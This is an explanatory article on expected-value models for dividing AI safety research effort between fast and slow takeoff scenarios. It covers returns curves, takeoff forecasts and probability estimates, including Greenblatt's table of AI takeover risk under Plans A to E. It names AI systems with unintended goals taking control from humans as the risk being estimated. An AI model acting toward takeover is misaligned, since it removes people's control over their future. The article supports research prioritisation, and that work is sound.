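# Expected-value models for splitting AI safety effort across takeoff scenarios

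## What a model for splitting safety effort calculates

Expected-value models for splitting AI safety effort are meant to help a person or organisation decide which possible future to prepare for. AI safety work is research, policy work and advocacy aimed at keeping advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Some of that work would help a great deal if AI developed one way and hardly at all if it developed another, and nobody can yet tell which way it will go. The modeller gives each possibility a probability, estimates what extra work would achieve in that case, and combines the two to compare ways of dividing the effort.

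### Takeoff and timelines

The scenarios differ in the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's (2014) terms, a fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one lasts years to decades. Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which concern how long it will be until AI first reaches some stated level. People who quote a timeline often have different levels in mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six possible end points, from the first system with a particular capability to human extinction.

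Someone can expect human-level AI very soon and still expect a slow takeoff, where AI then takes a long time to transform the real world. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe hold both views.

Authors also differ on where a takeoff starts and ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) starts it with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends it with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed this takes 18 months, which falls between "months" and "years". Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by its effects in the physical world, such as the pace of progress in batteries, materials and robotics. A probability of "fast takeoff" therefore means little until its author defines the start, the end and the cut-off between fast and slow.

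Forecasts of takeoff length vary widely even when they share the same start and end points. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites a set of such forecasts with medians from 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so each gives at least a one-in-ten chance that takeoff lasts longer than three and a half years. The theory is also unsettled. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) finds that the most explosive kind of growth, in which the curve of AI progress approaches vertical, is harder to reach than recent economic modelling suggests.

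### Why the useful work differs

People can try to keep a powerful AI in check by having weaker AI models, which they have more reason to trust, monitor it and help train it. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that this will work less well if capabilities rise rapidly. Research on such supervision is therefore worth more in a slow takeoff.

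Takeoff speed affects diplomacy differently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an earlier Forethought paper, argues that agreeing to share power after human-level AI and repairing slow-moving institutions are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to improve itself rapidly. In a fast takeoff, negotiators would have to rely almost entirely on what they had already settled, while a ten-year takeoff would leave some time for more talks.

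A slow takeoff can also make early work obsolete. The essay *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that very capable AI would change the economy, and probably politics, long before the most dangerous systems existed. A policy or an organisation designed for today's world might be irrelevant by the time anyone needed it. More foundational work would be more likely to stay useful, as would people who had already thought hard about the underlying problems.

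### The decision and the formula

Suppose someone must divide a fixed amount of effort, say 100 researcher-years, between work aimed at fast takeoff and work aimed at slow takeoff. Only one of the two scenarios will happen, and they must choose the split before anyone knows which. People usually judge such choices by expected value, which is the average of the possible results, with each result weighted by its probability.

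In a single scenario, the chance that things go well depends partly on how much relevant safety work people have done by the time it matters. Some of that work, O, will happen whatever the decision-maker does. The rest, E, is the decision-maker's own relevant effort. A returns curve, C, converts the total into a probability of success, C(O + E).

Relevant effort is not quite the same as effort spent. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applies a discount for "nearsightedness": people working today do not know what form the AI will take, so part of what they do will miss. In the other direction, some work aimed at one scenario also helps in another. If a fraction t of the work aimed at slow takeoff transfers to fast takeoff, then, leaving the discount aside,

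E(fast) = effort aimed at fast + t × effort aimed at slow

and a matching line holds for slow takeoff, with its own value of t.

Next comes the value of success, V, meaning how much better the future is if the safety problem is solved in that scenario than if it is not. It can differ between scenarios, since a world that survives a fast takeoff may be better or worse than one that survives a slow one. Last comes p, the probability that the scenario occurs. Multiplying the three and adding up over the scenarios gives the expected value of a split:

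EV = p(fast) × V(fast) × C(O + E in fast) + p(slow) × V(slow) × C(O + E in slow)

Each scenario has its own curve C, and a third or fourth scenario adds another term. The amounts of effort aimed at each scenario must add up to the fixed total.

### What one more unit is worth

To compare two splits, a decision-maker can ask what would happen if one unit of effort moved from one scenario to the other. The expected gain from one more unit aimed at a scenario is its marginal value. Without transfer, this is

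marginal value = p × V × slope of C

where the slope is the rise in the chance of success from one more unit of work. With transfer, the unit also earns a fraction t of the marginal value in the other scenario. The part without p, V × slope, corresponds to what Forethought calls leverage: the expected impact of effort if the scenario occurs, before any weighting by how likely it is.

The slope usually falls as work accumulates, which economists call diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide to choosing which problem to work on, gives the standard explanation that people take the best opportunities first, so later money and labour go to weaker ones.

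It helps to break the slope into two pieces that are easier to estimate:

slope = tractability ÷ total work

Tractability is how much a given proportional increase in work, such as a doubling, raises the chance of success. A scenario is more neglected when it will get less work from others, which makes one extra researcher a larger proportional increase. Dividing by total work accounts for this. 80,000 Hours multiplies three similar factors (scale, solvability and neglectedness) to get the good done per extra person or dollar. A model of takeoff scenarios also multiplies by the probability of each scenario.

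These factors can outweigh a difference in probability, as an invented example shows. It assumes that success is worth the same in both scenarios and that each doubling of total work adds five percentage points to the chance of success, and it ignores transfer.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 75% |
| Other work, in researcher-years | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Rise in the chance of success from 100 more researcher-years, if the scenario occurs | 0.69 points | 0.09 points |
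| The same rise, weighted by probability | 0.17 points | 0.07 points |

Slow takeoff is three times as likely, yet the 100 researcher-years do about two and a half times as much good aimed at fast takeoff. This is because slow takeoff gets eight times as much other work (second row), which more than cancels its threefold lead in probability. If it got only twice as much, the researcher-years would do more good aimed at slow takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave this kind of reason in 2014 when they recommended that safety research focus on fast takeoff, and their case depends on the estimate of other work.

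The formula treats p and O as facts that the decision-maker cannot change. That may be accurate enough for a technical project, but not for work meant to change the speed of takeoff. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026), for example, recommends that most nontechnical people in the field lobby for a pause or a much slower pace within 6 to 12 months. Such work moves probability from a faster scenario to a slower one, and its value depends on how much better the expected outcome is in the slower one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord similarly thought it reasonable to assume a fast takeoff when doing technical research but a mistake when choosing an overall strategy, because strategy may change the odds.

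### Whose effort it is

The same formula can give different answers to different users. If all the researchers and funders in the field could act together, they would control most of the safety work in every scenario. "Other work" would then include only what outsiders do, such as companies fixing faults that annoy their customers. The field's choices would change the total amount of work so much that it would need to know the shape of the whole returns curve, not just the slope at one point.

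A large funder is in a similar position on a smaller scale, because it could pay for the roughly 1,700 researcher-years that would use up fast takeoff's advantage in the example above. Money also has limits and uses that labour lacks. Forethought, comparing arrival dates, argues that new projects could not usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. A later arrival leaves time to build organisations, and perhaps a period when money can buy research from human-level AI under human control. Forethought therefore advises funders who want to reduce the risk of an AI takeover to focus on scenarios around 2035, while experienced people who can start work immediately should probably focus on earlier ones.

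One researcher changes the total effort so little that they need only compare the marginal value of work on each scenario. Their best choice will usually be to work on one scenario, even where the field as a whole should cover both. But personal fit also matters. 80,000 Hours estimates that top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, so differences in fit could outweigh the factor of two and a half in the example. A researcher who was three times as productive on slow-takeoff problems as on fast-takeoff ones would do better to work on slow takeoff.

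### Arrival date and speed

Most published models divide the future by when advanced AI arrives, not by takeoff speed. Counting from 2015, Cotton-Barratt compares human-level AI within 20 years with human-level AI in 20 to 70 years. Forethought considers full automation of AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* is about when large philanthropic funders should spend, given uncertainty over when advanced AI will arrive.

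In Cotton-Barratt's first model, the marginal value of work on a scenario is the scenario's probability times the chance that one more unit of work solves the problem. That chance is the relevance of today's work divided by the total resources the problem will eventually receive. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one (the median of eight answers), that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would receive 10 times the resources (medians of five answers each). The product, 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, is about 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was roughly three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less likely. In the paper's second model, where work now attracts more work later, extra work on the later scenario was about 1.5 times as valuable as extra work on the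 early one.

That algebra does not depend on dates. Cotton-Barratt notes that changing the cut-off does not affect the structure of the analysis, and the paper's appendix applies the same equations to any two existential risks. The equations work for any set of separate scenarios, including fast and slow takeoff, as long as each has a probability, an amount of other work and a measure of how much additional work would help.

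The numbers, however, don't carry over to takeoff scenarios. The 0.22 is a judgement about when AI will arrive, not about what follows. It is also badly out of date. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers at some point in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The factor of 10 for resources assumes decades more work before AI arrives. In a slow takeoff, the extra work would come after AI arrives, from a society that could already see the problem, so there is no reason to expect the same ratio.

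The published estimates also don't separate the date of AI's arrival from the speed of takeoff. Forethought expects takeoff to be slower if AI arrives later, partly because whatever makes progress difficult would both delay the arrival and lengthen the takeoff. Its 2027 and 2045 scenarios therefore differ in speed, but they also differ in other ways. For example, Forethought expects China to have more influence by 2045, which is the main reason its estimate of the future's value is lower for that scenario. Relabelling the two scenarios "fast" and "slow" would wrongly attribute the effect of China's influence to takeoff speed.

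A modeller can combine the timing and speed of takeoff to get four scenarios: early and fast, early and slow, late and fast, and late and slow. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* singles out the early and slow combination. The formula works equally well with four terms as with two, but each scenario needs its own probability, returns curve, estimate of other work and value of success.

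## Choosing the takeoff scenarios and their probabilities

### What makes a good set of scenarios

A modeller first has to choose the scenarios. They should be mutually exclusive, so that no future is counted twice, and together they should cover every future that matters, so that the probabilities add up to 100%. They should also call for different work, because otherwise it doesn't matter how people divide effort between them.

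The scenarios "fast takeoff" and "human-level AI before 2030" overlap, since both could happen. A model that uses both should define its scenarios as combinations, such as "early and fast". Gaps between scenarios are harder to spot. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe fast takeoffs that last months at most and slow ones that last years, so a takeoff of 14 months doesn't clearly fit either description. A single cut-off, such as one year, closes this gap.

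A takeoff can also stall. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates AI speeding up its own development. In some runs, superintelligence follows fully automated AI research within months. In others, the acceleration dies down and further progress has to wait for more computing power. A modeller has to include the probability of a stalled takeoff, either in the slow scenario or in a third one.

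Forethought chose its three arrival dates (2027, 2035 and 2045) because they call for different work. Supporting candidates for junior political office makes more sense for the two later dates, since the candidates would have time to rise. Detailed plans that rely on existing safety techniques are most valuable for 2027. The three dates are examples and don't cover every possibility, so anyone assigning them probabilities would first have to widen them into ranges, such as before 2031, 2031 to 2040, and after 2040.

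Each added scenario needs its own set of estimates. If all work aimed at a five-year takeoff would help just as much in a ten-year one, and vice versa, separating the two would add guesses to the model without changing the best split of effort.

### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) divides future scenarios by political will and lead time rather than takeoff speed. Political will here means how much governments and AI companies are prepared to do for safety. Lead time is how long whoever is ahead can spend on safety work before rivals catch up. The risk he considers is AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals their developers did not intend take control from humans.

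In a comment on the framework, Charbel Raphael listed Greenblatt's probability and takeover risk for each plan. Multiplying the two gives the plan's contribution to the overall risk.

| Plan | Who does the safety work | Time for it | Probability | Takeover risk in that case | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries cooperating closely, with a slow, controlled takeoff | 10 years | 5% | 7% | 0.35 points |
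| B | A focused effort, for which the US government secures time | 1–3 years | 10% | 13% | 1.3 points |
| C | The leading AI company, using up its lead | 2–9 months | 25% | 20% | 5 points |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support and limited computing power | Less than in Plan C | 45% | 45% | 20.25 points |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | 15% | 75% | 11.25 points |

The overall risk of takeover is about 38%. Plans C and D together have a 70% probability and account for two-thirds of that risk. Greenblatt concludes from these probabilities and risks that people should mainly work on making Plans C and D go well, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

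Plan D accounts for most of that. Plan E contributes more than twice as much risk as Plan C, so D and E would be the priorities based on the table's figures alone. The case for prioritising C over E depends on what extra work could achieve. In Plan E, almost nobody who could use safety research would be trying to, and Greenblatt advises building political will instead.

A scenario's contribution to overall risk is the most risk that safety work on it could remove, not the marginal value of that work. If a year of research would cut the risk by the same fraction in every plan, a year on Plan E would do 2.25 times as much good as a year on Plan C. The year on Plan C would do more good only if it cut that plan's risk by a fraction more than 2.25 times as large.

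The five plans also give little information about takeoff speed. Plan A includes a slow takeoff by design, but the small, poorly supported team in Plan D could face either a fast or a slow one. A modeller should therefore not use the 45% for Plan D as an estimate of the probability of fast takeoff.

### How speed and arrival date are linked

A model that covers both takeoff speed and arrival date needs a probability for each combination. Multiplying the probability of an early arrival by the probability of a fast takeoff gives the right answer only if the two are independent. Most people who have written about them think they are related, but disagree about whether an early arrival makes a fast takeoff more or less likely.

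Forethought expects takeoff to be slower if AI arrives later, partly because difficult problems would delay both AI's arrival and the takeoff. The order of automation also matters. AI could speed up its own development by improving its software, designing better chips, or helping to manufacture more of them. Developers will probably automate the faster of these feedback loops first, so an early takeoff would run mostly on software improvements, while a later one would be more likely to depend on chip production, which takes longer to expand.

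The forum essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the opposite view, that a slow takeoff is more likely if AI comes soon. Its two authors were reconstructing the thinking behind OpenAI's strategy and did not fully accept it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that short timelines seemed easier to coordinate and more likely to lead to a slow takeoff.

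The argument is partly political. When the essay appeared, only a handful of companies were building the most advanced AI, all of them Western and most openly concerned about the risks. They could agree to slow down more easily than the larger and more varied group that might exist later. The rest of the argument concerns "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use. If chips pile up for years before someone finds the right method, AI could then improve very quickly.

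The invented figures below show why the link between AI's arrival time and takeoff speed matters. In every column, AI has a 60% chance of arriving early and takeoff has a 50% chance of being fast, and only the link between the two changes.

| | No link | Early arrival makes fast takeoff more likely (Forethought) | Early arrival makes slow takeoff more likely (the forum essay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | 30% | 40% | 20% |
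| Early and slow | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Late and fast | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Late and slow | 20% | 30% | 10% |

The link between arrival time and takeoff speed matters even when comparing only fast and slow takeoff. On Forethought's view, 80% of the probability of fast takeoff comes from early arrival, when the safety field is still small, compared with 40% on the opposite view. If Forethought is right, fast takeoff is therefore more neglected, which strengthens the case for working on it.

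The link also determines how evidence about arrival time should change the probability of fast takeoff. With the figures above, if new evidence raises the chance of early arrival from 60% to 80%, the probability of fast takeoff rises from 50% to 58% on Forethought's view and falls to 42% on the opposite view.

The AI Futures Model gives some support to Forethought. It can measure how strongly AI research feeds on itself by comparing how long successive doublings of AI's contribution take. In 17% of all runs, each doubling takes no more than about 70% as long as the one before. Among runs in which AI outperforms the best human programmers by 2027, the figure is 35%. But the modellers built in part of this result by assuming that AI's coding ability and its skill at choosing research directions tend to improve together. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, doubts the link between early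 and fast takeoff. He thinks takeoff might be extremely fast after a long wait, because many chips would have accumulated by then.

Both sides could be partly right, since software feedback loops and unused chips can affect the same takeoff. The political argument looks weaker than the technical ones. It depends on companies agreeing to slow down, and one reader of the forum essay objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on technology, not company choices. With so little evidence, a modeller should run the model with each of the three columns and see whether the best split changes.

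### Current estimates of takeoff speed

The AI Futures Project published a takeoff model with detailed probabilities in December 2025. Takeoff in the model starts with an "automated coder", which can replace a company's entire programming staff. It ends with superintelligence, whose lead over the best humans at virtually all mental tasks is twice as large as their lead over the median professional. With inputs chosen by co-author Eli Lifland, the model gives a 26% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 43% chance that it lasts less than three.

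Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%. The model leaves out automation of chip-making and the wider economy, which Lifland thinks could make a substantial difference within a year or so. AI companies with vast amounts of AI labour could also switch to research that needs less computing power.

Lifland and colleagues' updated forecasts from November 2026 give only arrival dates, but they imply a minimum probability of a rapid takeoff. The group estimates a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development. AI able to replace human AI researchers did not yet exist when they wrote, so if the more general AI arrives before 2028, the step from one to the other must take less than about 14 months.

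| Estimate | Start | End | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs, December 2025 | AI replaces all programmers | Superintelligence | 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 years |
| Lifland's own view, December 2025 | The same | The same | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 years |
| Implied by Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI replaces all AI researchers | AI beats top experts at virtually everything | At least 35–65% under 14 months, without a deliberate slowdown |

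The last row covers an interval that starts later and ends earlier than the others, so its higher figures do not necessarily mean that the group now expects a faster takeoff. All three rows come from the same small group, and the field as a whole may disagree more. The shortest median forecast cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* is 9 months, which implies a better than even chance of a takeoff shorter than a year.

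The 35–65% estimate is conditional on no deliberate slowdown, so a modeller also has to account for the chance of one. If there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would push the more general AI past 2027, the estimate falls to 28–52%.

The choice of cut-off between fast and slow takeoff can matter as much as the choice of forecaster. Lifland's view implies a 30% probability of fast takeoff if "fast" means under a year and 60% if it means under three years. In the earlier invented example, where slow takeoff gets eight times as much other work, extra effort does more good aimed at fast takeoff if the probability of fast takeoff is above about 12%, so both cut-offs favour fast takeoff. If slow takeoff got only twice as much other work, the threshold would be about 34%, and moving the cut-off from one year to three would shift the best use of extra effort from slow takeoff to fast. Moving the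 cut-off would also require a new estimate of other work, because a two-year takeoff leaves more time for it than a two-month one.

All of these numbers are uncertain. Kokotajlo trusts the AI Futures Model less on takeoff speed than on timelines, and thinks disputes about how to model takeoff matter more than the exact value of any input. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed the model to reflect that developers have to train a new AI before software improvements take effect, which lowered its probability of very fast takeoffs (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

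The model's arrival dates are also sensitive to its inputs. METR (2026), which tests AI capabilities, points out that one disputed input can move the date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This input determines whether each doubling in the length of task that AI can complete is easier than the last. METR's own simpler model covers only timelines. It treats programming and research judgement as a single skill, and METR does not regard it as a forecast of takeoff.

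### How past forecasts have gone wrong

Past forecasting errors can suggest which way to adjust an estimate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

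Some of the misses were large. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

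Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd's forecast for AI revenue may turn out too high. The most aggressive scenarios predicted faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depicts AI going from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's one-year takeoff would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

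Todd's results are a reason to move a typical expert's estimate of the arrival date earlier. They are weaker evidence about takeoff speed, because all the forecasts concern progress before takeoff. The errors also have common causes, so together they provide less evidence than independent errors would. For instance, Todd had been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and this doubt made several of the forecasts slower.

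Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's published figures that in November 2026, AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive set of inputs had implied a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up by that date. AI accelerating its own development is the mechanism behind most fast-takeoff scenarios, so this is some evidence for a faster takeoff as well as an earlier one. It doesn't show whether the acceleration will continue once AI has replaced human researchers, which depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how much computing power the experiments need.

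Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these updates but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of AI replacing human AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen that year, and also against plans that assume they won't.

### Work that changes the probabilities

The basic formula holds the probabilities fixed, so it leaves out the main effect of work that changes them. Campaigning for an international agreement could make a slow takeoff more likely, and publishing a method that lets AI improve itself could make a fast one more likely.

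Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrated the problem in 2014 with neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. Such a system would be hard to understand and control, which would be especially bad in a fast takeoff. Someone who assumed a fast takeoff would therefore oppose building it. But a system that is hard to understand may also be worse at improving itself, and so less likely to take off fast. Because they thought a slow takeoff would be much safer, they suggested that neuromorphic AI might be preferable overall. They also warned that drawing attention to the power of self-improving AI could encourage people to build it.

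Including such effects requires an extra term. Let W be the expected value of the future in a scenario:

W = B + V × C(O + E)

B is the value of the future if nobody solves the safety problem, and V × C is the expected improvement from the chance that somebody does. The basic formula could leave B out, because effort that cannot change the probabilities cannot change B's contribution either. Once the probabilities can move, B matters if failure would be worse in one scenario than in the other. For a small amount of work, the total gain is

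p(fast) × change in W(fast) + p(slow) × change in W(slow) + change in p(slow) × [W(slow) − W(fast)]

The first two terms cover improvements within each scenario, and the last covers the shift from fast to slow. Anyone who assumes a fast takeoff from the start sets p(fast) to 100% and the change in p(slow) to zero, so the last term is zero and efforts to slow takeoff appear worthless.

We can use Greenblatt's figures to gauge how large the last term could be. Suppose campaigners moved one percentage point of probability from Plan E, where the takeover risk is 75%, to Plan D, where it is 45%. Overall risk would fall by 0.3 points. Safety researchers working within Plan D would have to cut its risk from 45% to about 44.3% to achieve the same reduction. Moving a point from D to C would remove 0.25 points of risk, but moving one from C to B would remove only 0.07, and from B to A only 0.06. On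 these numbers, getting companies to make a modest effort reduces risk more per point of probability moved than turning a fairly serious effort into an international one.

The calculation assumes that a world that only just reaches Plan D is as safe as a typical Plan D world, which probably overstates its safety. It also does not estimate how much work it would take to shift the probability by one percentage point.

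Efforts to delay AI are also difficult to model because they can affect both arrival date and takeoff speed, and the link between the two in a forecast may not hold when the delay is deliberate. One of Forethought's reasons for expecting later takeoffs to be slower is that both would happen if AI were hard to improve. A law that delayed AI would not make it harder to improve, so this part of the link would not apply.

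A delay might even make takeoff faster. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* warns that a ban on large training runs would let unused computing power build up. One commenter on the essay guessed that a pause might add six months before takeoff but remove three months during it. On that guess, a pause would reduce the useful time for safety work only if a month during takeoff were worth more than twice as much as a month before. Another commenter thought it was worth ten times as much for alignment research, because people would know far more about the systems they were trying to make safe. These are rough guesses, but a model of a pause needs estimates of both the time gained and lost and the relative value of a month during takeoff.

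## Choosing how success responds to extra effort

Each scenario also needs a returns curve, which maps total work to the chance of success. There have been no past takeoffs to fit this curve to, so the modeller has to pick a shape that reflects how hard the problem might be. That choice can determine whether the model's best allocation spreads effort across scenarios or concentrates it.

### Logarithmic returns

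Cotton-Barratt set out the usual starting point in 2014, in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. In this model, a problem has a fixed difficulty, D, and work on it achieves nothing until the total reaches D units, which solves the problem completely. Nobody knows D in advance, so the chance of success with x units of work is the probability that D is at most x.

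For some problems, people can't even guess the order of magnitude of D. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this is that there is no amount X for which they would put more than a 30% chance on D lying between X and 10X. A simple way to model such ignorance is to spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that D is as likely to fall between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 10,000. If D0 is the least work that could plausibly be enough, and D1 is the most that could plausibly be necessary, then for any x between them

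C(x) = ln(x/D0) ÷ ln(D1/D0)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With D0 at 100 researcher-years and D1 at a million, 1,000 researcher-years give a 25% chance of success, 10,000 give 50% and 100,000 give 75%.

The slope of this curve is 1 ÷ [x × ln(D1/D0)], so an extra researcher-year is worth half as much in a scenario with twice as much total work. Tractability is 1 ÷ ln(D1/D0), which is the same everywhere in the range. If both scenarios have the same range of possible difficulties, tractability cancels out of the comparison, which is why Cotton-Barratt's 2015 models can use simple ratios.

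Even a large disagreement about the range has a modest effect. Cotton-Barratt points out that tractability only halves if the difficulty is spread over six orders of magnitude instead of three. The earlier invented example, in which each doubling of work added five percentage points, corresponds to a range of about six orders of magnitude.

If people have done z units of work without finding a solution, and would have recognised one, D must be larger than z. Ruling out the easier possibilities makes the remaining ones more likely, so extra work is worth more than it first seemed. If the problem is the same in both scenarios, this raises both marginal values in the same proportion and leaves the best split unchanged. Because the problem might be impossible, the modeller should also multiply the curve by the chance that a solution exists. This changes the best split if a solution is less likely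 to exist in a fast takeoff than in a slow one.

Logarithmic returns fit poorly when people know more about the problem. If any solution would need 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing, no smaller effort can succeed. If a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 researcher-years, the chance of success jumps when effort reaches that level.

AI safety may also consist of many problems rather than one. In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt considers a field whose problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, where harder problems are no more valuable than easier ones and no single discovery dominates. Such a field has about as many problems that take 10 to 100 units of work each as problems that take 100 to 1,000, but the harder group takes ten times as much work to solve. If researchers start with the easiest problems, each tenfold increase in total work adds about the same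 benefit, which again gives a logarithmic curve.

Returns look logarithmic in some real fields. For example, Cotton-Barratt notes that the cumulative number of new drugs approved in the US has grown roughly linearly while research spending has grown exponentially. This may not hold at the beginning of a field, when returns could be higher, or at the end, when they could be lower.

### Power-law returns

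A power law allows returns to diminish more slowly:

C(x) = (x/D1)^η

Here D1 is the amount of work that guarantees success, and η is a number between 0 and 1. With η at 0.5, a scenario with four times as much work has half the marginal value, whereas with logarithmic returns it would have a quarter. Neglectedness therefore matters less and the probability of each scenario matters more. This can change which scenario ranks first.

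Cotton-Barratt cites some evidence for η = 0.5. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared how many first-rate contributors a field has with how many contributors it has in total, and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root one in new fields. AI safety is a fairly new field. However, it is unclear how well a count of first-rate contributors measures progress.

If safety is a single problem with an unknown threshold, a modeller who uses a power law assumes that the problem is probably hard. With η at 0.5, a square-root curve, there is a 68% chance that D lies in the top tenfold range, between D1/10 and D1. That is too high to pass the 30% test for being very unsure. To pass, η would have to be below about 0.15, which makes the curve close to logarithmic. A modeller who uses a square-root curve therefore needs a reason other than uncertainty about D, such as Wagner-Döbler's results.

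Returns can also diminish faster than logarithmically. Someone who knows only that z units of work have failed to solve a problem might model its difficulty with a Pareto distribution, which makes difficulties not far above z the most likely. The chance of success with a total of x units is then 1 − (z/x)^α, where a higher α means an easier problem. If α is 0.5, doubling the total work cuts the marginal value by a factor of 2.8, which strengthens the case for adding effort to the scenario with less work.

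At the end of the 2015 paper, Cotton-Barratt warns that much of its result comes from the logarithmic assumption, and that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the conclusions.

### S-shaped returns

An S-shaped curve is nearly flat at first, then climbs steeply and flattens out again. It suits someone who thinks they know roughly how much work the problem needs. An example is the logistic curve

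C(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(x − 70)/8))

The chance of success reaches 50% at 70 units of work, and the 8 sets how gradually it rises. This is equivalent to assuming that the problem needs an unknown amount of work, with about a 90% chance that the amount is between 46 and 94 units.

Suppose fast and slow takeoff are equally likely, each has this curve, nobody else is working on either, and nothing transfers between them.

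| Effort available | Chance of success with an even split | Chance of success with all effort on one scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 7.6% | 49% |
| 140 units | 50% | 50% |
| 200 units | 98% | 50% |

With 100 units, an even split gives neither scenario nearly enough, while putting everything into one almost guarantees success there but leaves nothing for the other. With 200 units there is enough for both, and putting everything into one wastes half of it. At 140 units the split makes no difference, because any gain in one scenario exactly matches the loss in the other. With power-law returns, an even split between these identical scenarios would be best at every budget, because the first units in each are the most valuable.

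The example gives small teams a reason to concentrate that is unrelated to probability or neglectedness, but the reason holds only if they know the difficulty to within a factor of about two. A reader commenting on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's 2014 post asked whether their advice to focus on fast takeoff depended on where each scenario sat on an S-shaped curve. Cotton-Barratt replied that this probably called for only a modest adjustment, because the arguments about difficulty were not robust enough to justify a narrow range. He said the S-shape was plausible if the horizontal axis showed work on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the amount of work. In that case, extra work would probably do more good towards the left of the curve than in the middle.

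The curve C(x) = x ÷ (x + 70) shows why. It also reaches 50% at 70 units and looks like an S on a logarithmic scale, but it implies a 90% range for the difficulty of about 4 to 1,330 units.

| Total work | Narrow range: chance of success | Narrow range: gain from one more unit | Wide range: chance of success | Wide range: gain from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.02 points | 22% | 0.86 points |
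| 50 | 7.6% | 0.88 points | 42% | 0.49 points |
| 70 | 50% | 3.1 points | 50% | 0.36 points |
| 90 | 92% | 0.88 points | 56% | 0.27 points |
| 120 | 99.8% | 0.02 points | 63% | 0.19 points |

With the wide range, the first units of effort are worth the most, and an even split does better at both budgets, with 42% against 29% for 100 units and 59% against 37% for 200.

But Cotton-Barratt's reply holds only if the uncertainty is very wide. For curves of this family, the slow start disappears only when the top of the 90% range for the difficulty is at least 360 times the bottom. If the top is only 19 times the bottom, each extra unit of work adds more than the last until the chance of success reaches 25%, and with 100 units, an even split and full concentration give almost the same chance of success, about 34%. Someone whose estimate of the difficulty spans a single order of magnitude should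 therefore still take the possibility of a threshold seriously.

### Nearly hopeless and nearly safe scenarios

On a logistic curve, the value of extra work depends on how likely success already is. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) uses this type of curve to study outcomes whose difficulty is unknown. Each unit of effort shifts the log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same amount, α. If c is the current chance of success, the gain from one more unit is

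α × c × (1 − c)

The gain from extra effort is greatest when the chance of success is 50%, and about 25 times smaller when it is 1% or 99%. A nearly hopeless scenario would need many more units of effort before the odds became reasonable, while a nearly safe one has little risk left to remove. *Success without dignity*, an essay on avoiding AI takeover, uses the same curve to argue that extra safety work is now very valuable, because "We aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve".

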